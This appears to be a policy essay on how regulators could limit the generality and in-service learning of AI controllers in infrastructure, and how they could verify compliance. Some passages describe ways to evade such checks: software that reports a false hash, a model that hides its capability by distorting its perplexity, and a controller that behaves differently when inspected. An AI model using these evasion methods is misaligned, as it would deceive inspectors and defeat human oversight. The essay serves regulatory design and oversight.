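Regulators should first require operators to restrict a controller's permissions, but operators can block only the kinds of misuse that someone has thought of. A plant's controller may need a connection to fetch weather forecasts or report faults, and a more capable agent can find more ways to misuse that connection. As a second precaution, regulators should limit the system's generality in functions where one overlooked kind of misuse could lead to a disaster.

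### When generality helps

The best argument against a minimum-capability rule is that a more general system may cope better with rare emergencies. When a DC-10 lost all its normal flight controls in 1989, no procedure covered the failure, and the crew improvised by steering with engine thrust. A narrow controller can respond only to situations that its designers anticipated or its training data included. A general model might use knowledge from other fields, for example by recognising that the grey dust blocking a filter is volcanic ash.

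This benefit has to outweigh any new mistakes in ordinary operation. Suppose emergencies that defeat the narrow controller occur at a rate *r* per hour, a general controller would handle a fraction *s* of them safely, and it would add ordinary accidents at a rate *m*. The general controller is safer if

*sr* > *m*

If such emergencies happen once in 100,000 hours and the general controller handles half of them, *m* must be below one in 200,000 hours. By the 3/*n* rule, 600,000 hours of ordinary operation without an accident would be enough to show this, which is feasible for a large fleet. If the emergencies happen only once in 100 million hours, the same demonstration takes 600 million hours, or 68 years for 1,000 machines running day and night. Engineers would also have to show that *s* is one half, which is difficult when the emergencies are rare and unlike one another.

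Generality is easier to justify where unusual situations are common, as in city driving, than where a simple controller almost never fails, as in metro signalling. Even where a simple controller is reliable, a general model could still help by advising a person. For example, a grid operator facing an unfamiliar blackout could ask it for a plan, check the plan and carry it out through the usual controls.

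Narrow systems also tend to fail where they interact. If a company replaces one general controller with ten narrow ones, each may work well alone, but there are 45 pairs that might interfere with each other. One controller could slow a pump to save electricity while another speeds up a second pump to restore the pressure. Engineers can reduce the number of interactions by giving each controller its own equipment and a fixed priority, but they have to analyse the connections as carefully as the controllers.

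Regulators could compare a narrow and a general model directly by running both on the same control task, with the same sensors and faults, but they appear to have no such test for a safety function in infrastructure. Rudin's work on New York City's electricity grid offers less direct evidence. A team predicted failures from messy records, including cable accounts from as early as the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The readable models then helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and the most accurate predictors in the end were simple.

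That project compared complex models with simple ones, not general models with narrow ones, and its models predicted failures instead of controlling equipment. The result is a good reason to try a simple model first when the data are tables of meaningful quantities, as they are in many plants. It does not support doing the same for camera images, and Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision.

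### Would a performance rule be enough?

A critic could argue that performance rules are enough, because they would already exclude an unreliable general model. A presumption in favor of the narrowest *adequate* system could even make machines more dangerous. Suppose the law allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A narrow controller just meets that limit, while a general one fails only once in a million hours. Because the narrow controller is adequate, the presumption would require the company to use it, even though it fails ten times as often.

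A regulator can avoid that result by borrowing Rudin's condition and applying the presumption only when the narrower system is at least as safe. The presumption then adds little where people can measure safety directly. An insulin trial or a comparison of crash rates already shows which system is safer, and the regulator has no reason to reject that system for being general.

The presumption in favour of simple systems is more useful where no feasible trial could measure the failure rate, as with a reactor shutdown system. If a design is small enough for assessors to read and analyse completely, their analysis is some of the best evidence they can get of whether the system meets a performance rule.

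Any list of forbidden technologies also goes out of date, as the row on AI in IEC 61508 has. A ban on "general models" written in 2026 could be as hard to interpret in 2046 as that row is now, or could exclude a later kind of general model that engineers can verify. An expiry date would force regulators to reconsider the ban, but a presumption is more flexible because a maker with better evidence can rebut it at any time.

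The case for limiting generality is therefore strong for some functions and weak for others:

| Function | Can a simpler system do it? | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a reactor or closing a valve at a pressure limit | Yes, completely | Ban on general models, with an expiry date |
| Setting pump speeds within fixed safety limits | Usually | Duty to justify, strict permissions and a limit on sharing |
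| Detecting people from a car | Not without a learned model | Performance rule, with no preference for narrower systems |
| Planning the response to an unfamiliar blackout | Only partly | General model may advise, but a person decides |

A ban for the functions in the first row would have little downside, because engineers already use simple controllers for them. It would mainly stop a company from replacing a working shutdown system with a general model to save money. Pump control needs a more flexible rule, because a better program can save energy while a separate system enforces the safety limits. The company's written justification should then cover its reasons for choosing AI, the permissions it grants, and the other utilities that use the same model.

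## Could such rules be enforced?

Inspectors can enforce a ban on learning only if it defines learning in terms they can check. Forbidding changes to an AI system's weights would not be enough, although such a rule seems checkable because weights are numbers in a file. Some AI systems change their behaviour while their weights stay fixed, and makers can replace frozen weights so often that freezing them has little effect.

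### Frozen weights and a growing memory

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as reading an alarm, looking up the pump's manual and ordering a part. Many agents also save notes in a file and add them to the model's input on later runs. The output then depends on three things:

output = *f*(weights, present input, notes)

Suppose an operator at a waterworks tells the agent that an overheating alarm on pump 3 was false, and the agent writes the note "ignore pump 3 alarms". Six months later the pump really overheats and the agent does nothing. The agent has learned in service, even though its weights haven't changed since it was approved.

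A Kalman filter's stored numbers describe the machine's situation, whereas an adaptive controller's stored gains govern how the controller responds. An agent's notes can do either. "Tank 2 is half full" describes the situation and "ignore pump 3 alarms" governs the response, but both are sentences in the same file, so an inspector would have to read and interpret each one.

It may be easier to check how long past information affects a controller. In a simple Kalman filter with *K* at 0.2, each new measurement reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a fifth. After 50 more measurements, an old one counts about 1/70,000 as much as the newest. By contrast, a note keeps its full effect until someone deletes it. A regulator could therefore require the agent to return to its approved starting state at fixed intervals, such as the start of each shift. Staff would have to tell it again about a valve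 under repair, but engineers could test it from a known starting point.

### Three definitions

A regulator could define a non-learning controller by its weights, by its behaviour or by its approval:

- *Fixed weights*: the trained weights stay the same in service.
- *Fixed behaviour*: the same input always gives the same output, as in the FDA's 2019 definition of a locked algorithm.
- *No unapproved change*: nothing that governs the controller's responses changes without a new approval.

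| Machine | Fixed weights | Fixed behaviour | No unapproved change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Passes | Fails if "input" means only the latest reading | Passes if its estimate counts as operating data |
| Pump that keeps tuning its gains | Passes if only trained weights count | Fails if "input" means only the latest reading | Fails, unless the approval covers a range of gains |
| Model that its maker updates every night | Passes between updates | Passes between updates | Fails, unless someone approves each version |
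| Agent with frozen weights and notes | Passes | Fails if "input" excludes the notes | Fails if the notes count as part of the controller |

The second definition depends on what "input" means. If it means the latest reading, the definition excludes the Kalman filter and even cruise control, whose running sum depends on earlier readings. If it means every reading since the machine was new, the definition includes any learning program that makes no random choices, because the same history always produces the same result.

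The third definition works best when retraining is frequent. No fixed interval separates retraining from continuous learning, since a maker can move gradually from yearly updates to hourly ones. The distinction depends on whether someone with the power to refuse checks each version before it runs. If each assessment took one assessor 30 working days, weekly updates would require 1,560 days of work a year, or about seven full-time assessors for one product. Makers would therefore press for automatic approval against tests agreed in advance, as in the FDA's change control plans. Such approval would be a real check only if the maker could not alter the tests.

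The EU's Machinery Regulation, published on EUR-Lex, partly avoids the problem by banning only changes that "could lead to hazardous situations". A harmless calibration is therefore legal, however the machine performs it. But an inspector has to judge whether a change is dangerous, which is harder than finding out whether anything changed.

The regulation leaves open whether frozen networks count as "self-evolving" components, which need an independent assessment. In a company blog post, Cristal Standards (2025) argues that they count. But the regulation requires makers to assess hazards that may arise during the machine's lifecycle from "an intended evolution" of its behaviour. This wording suggests changes after sale.

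### Checking that nothing has changed

A rule might require a pump's software and weights to match the approved version. The maker's version-control system records each version, who changed it and when. Those records establish which version the maker meant to install, but they don't establish that the pump contains it.

An inspector can help to close that gap by comparing cryptographic hashes of the pump's files with those in the approval. A hash is a short code calculated from a file of any size, and is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256 method. Changing one digit of one weight produces a completely different code, and no published method can construct a second file with the same code.

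A match proves that the files are the same, but an inspector could still miss a change in three ways:

- The approval may list too few files. A hash of the weights does not cover the settings, the software library that does the arithmetic or an agent's notes.
- The controller may load the approved weights into working memory and then alter that copy.
- Dishonest software in the pump could report the expected hash instead of calculating it.

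A separate security chip can deal with the third problem. It measures the software at start-up and signs the result together with a random number the inspector just supplied, so the pump cannot reuse an old answer. This check would miss any change made after start-up. A stronger safeguard is to run the controller from memory that its hardware cannot write to.

Signatures also control updates. The maker signs each new version with a secret key, and the pump installs only versions with a valid signature. This keeps out attackers who lack the key, but the maker can still sign a version that no regulator has seen. A regulator could require a second signature from the assessor. The pump should also block older versions with known faults, since their signatures remain valid.

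Event recorders let inspectors check a machine's behaviour as well as its software files. Inspectors replay the recorded inputs through the approved software and compare its commands with those the machine gave. If one command in 1,000 differs, a random sample of 3,000 commands has about a 95% chance of including at least one difference. This method misses changes that affect only situations the machine has not yet encountered.

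The Machinery Regulation requires some of these records. A machine must be able to identify its safety software at any time and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. The log of uploaded safety software must cover five years, but self-evolving machines need to keep data on their safety decisions for only one year. Two years after an accident, investigators might know which version was running but have no record of its safety decisions. A controller that rewrites its own weights uploads nothing, so it might leave no entry in the upload log. The duty to collect evidence of changes should cover that case.

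Remote models are harder to check. A vendor's product may be a small local program that sends readings to a model in a data centre. The local program's hash stays the same even if the provider replaces the model, and the operator cannot hash weights stored on the provider's computers. A contract can require the provider to keep a named version available. The operator can also send the same test inputs every day and check whether the outputs change, but this would catch only large changes.

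For safety functions, a regulator could require the model to run on site. The Machinery Regulation goes some way towards this by requiring that a lost network connection not create a hazard, so a machine that relied on a remote model would need a safe local fallback anyway.

### Volkswagen's software update

Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows that a company can use software to evade a regulator. From the 2009 model year, software in its American diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements that exposed the difference.

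That year Volkswagen also updated the software in cars already on the road. It told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars, but later admitted that the new version also used the angle of the steering wheel to recognise tests more reliably. After a recall that was supposed to fix the problem, California's regulator retested cars and found that their emissions were still too high.

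Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

Volkswagen's software did not learn, and the checks described above would have had little effect. The cars ran the company's official software, so hashes and signatures would have matched. Laboratory tests missed the violation because the software recognised them. Road measurements revealed it, and the threat to withhold approval forced Volkswagen to admit it. A controller that learned from its inspection results might also come to behave differently during inspections, even if nobody intended it to.

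### Who can force compliance?

Requiring approval before sale is powerful because the maker earns nothing until it satisfies the regulator. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that need independent assessment, including self-evolving safety components. Approval before sale doesn't cover machines already in use. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the regulation now defines "substantial modification" and will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. A factory that adds a learning module to an old press may therefore have new duties, but it has none for its unmodified presses.

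Licences give a regulator power over machines already in use. California barred Waymo from freeways six days after three of its cars drove into a construction closure. The state could act that quickly because Waymo needed its permission to operate.

Public buyers can set such rules by contract, without a new law. A city that buys pumps can require frozen software, on-site models and a right of inspection. The terms bind only that supplier, and the city needs someone able to check compliance.

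Insurers could make learning controllers more expensive to use. If an insurer believes that learning adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $50 million loss, it should add at least $50,000 to the annual premium. But insurers have few accident records for learning controllers, so that probability would be a guess.

Liability applies only after harm, but the prospect of it may influence designs earlier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. That gives makers a reason to limit learning even where no regulator forbids it.

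All of these methods are weakest where operators are small and numerous. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to their routine inspections, but several states and industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement. Inspecting every system for two days once every five years would take 20,000 working days a year, or about 90 full-time inspectors. Having a few specialists approve each product centrally would cost less, since local inspectors would then only need to check that the installed software's hash matches the approved version's.

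A controller from the 1990s probably cannot check a signature, but it probably does not learn either. The risk arises when the operator adds a learning "optimiser" that sends the controller new targets. The controller's software still matches its records, but the plant behaves differently. Inspectors therefore need to examine everything that can send the controller a target.

The United States lets medical-device makers plan changes in advance, while Europe has no direct equivalent. A maker could sell the same device in both places with learning switched on in one and off in the other, and whether the device was legal would then depend on a single setting.

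### Can a law measure generality?

A regulator cannot use hashes to enforce a minimum-capability rule, because a hash identifies a model but doesn't show what it can do. The EU's AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidance uses 10²³ training operations, combined with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indicator of such a model. But Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* points out that training methods differ in how much capability they produce from the same amount of computation.

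In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki wanted shared limits on AI development based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*]

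A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. An enforceable law would need to specify where the first limit is, who checks compliance and what happens to a company that breaks the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal specifies none of these.

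Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss could therefore push companies to rely more on that stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on perplexity, which is calculated from loss, would treat them almost alike.

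Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, explain how a company could cheat. A very capable model could manage without the letter Z, but if it gave every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear useless. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler version. If a model with a perplexity of 10 gave the correct word a one-in-a-million chance in one case out of 50 and was otherwise unchanged, its perplexity would rise to about 12.6.

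Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain a model briefly to reveal hidden abilities. They still support a perplexity limit, because companies could amend an imperfect standard and add other limits.

Even an honest perplexity figure would be little use to a water regulator. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how many kinds of task it can perform, and a pump controller that predicts no text has no perplexity. Any fixed number would also soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that AI capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If, for example, the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in the two years a law might take to pass.

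American lawmakers have tried listing traits instead of setting a number. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, covers any "precursor" characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits, and a system with any one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models now in use.

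The bill's definition of superintelligence is just as hard to apply. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, the definition includes systems that someone "can easily" modify to match human abilities across many tasks. An inspector would have to judge what a model might become as well as what it can do. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and according to Reason, the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Such a vague definition could therefore deter companies from harmless uses.

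### Limiting what a system can command

A controller's connections and commands are much easier to inspect than its intelligence. A regulator could let a model run a pump at between 20% and 80% of full speed, change the speed by no more than five percentage points a minute, and communicate with nothing else. Whether the model is a ten-line program or a frontier language model, an inspector can trace the cables, read the network rules and send a forbidden command to see whether a separate fixed device blocks it.

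If a model only gives advice, the plant can send it data through a one-way link whose hardware cannot carry signals back. The Machinery Regulation similarly limits a self-evolving machine's task and movement space.

Commands that are individually permitted can still be dangerous in sequence. A valve may be safe both open and closed, but closing it suddenly on water flowing at one metre per second can raise the pressure in a steel pipe by about ten atmospheres. The limits therefore have to cover speed and order as well as position. They also cannot prevent a model from giving a person bad advice. An inspection may be out of date the next day if a technician adds a connection.

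### Ban, presumption or expiry date

A flat ban is the simplest rule to inspect, because the inspector only has to check for the forbidden feature, but its effectiveness depends on how that feature is defined. A ban on changing weights would not cover the agent's notes, and a ban on changing behaviour might cover Kalman filters. Flat bans work best for features with a clear physical test, such as writable program memory in a reactor's shutdown system.

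A presumption with written exceptions, like the "not recommended" rating in European rail, can work with a less exact definition because the maker of a harmless device that falls within the rule can explain why it is safe. But this requires assessors with enough time and skill to reject poor explanations. If they almost never refuse, the presumption only adds paperwork. Regulators could publish the exceptions so that outside engineers can challenge them.

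An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a rule as the evidence changes. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. But infrastructure machines outlast rules with expiry dates. A train that runs for 30 years would outlast five successive five-year rules, so the law must state whether equipment approved under an old rule may stay in service.

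Larsen and colleagues warn that under a perplexity limit, companies would accumulate improvements they could not use, and might then advance very quickly once the limit was relaxed. Makers of controllers could also do this when a ban on learning expires, so a regulator should allow learning on a few machines first.

OpenAI's proposal would relax each limit when developers show that their safeguards are adequate, not on a fixed date, so that no limit lapses while the danger remains. But someone independent has to judge the evidence, or the developers will decide for themselves when a limit no longer applies.
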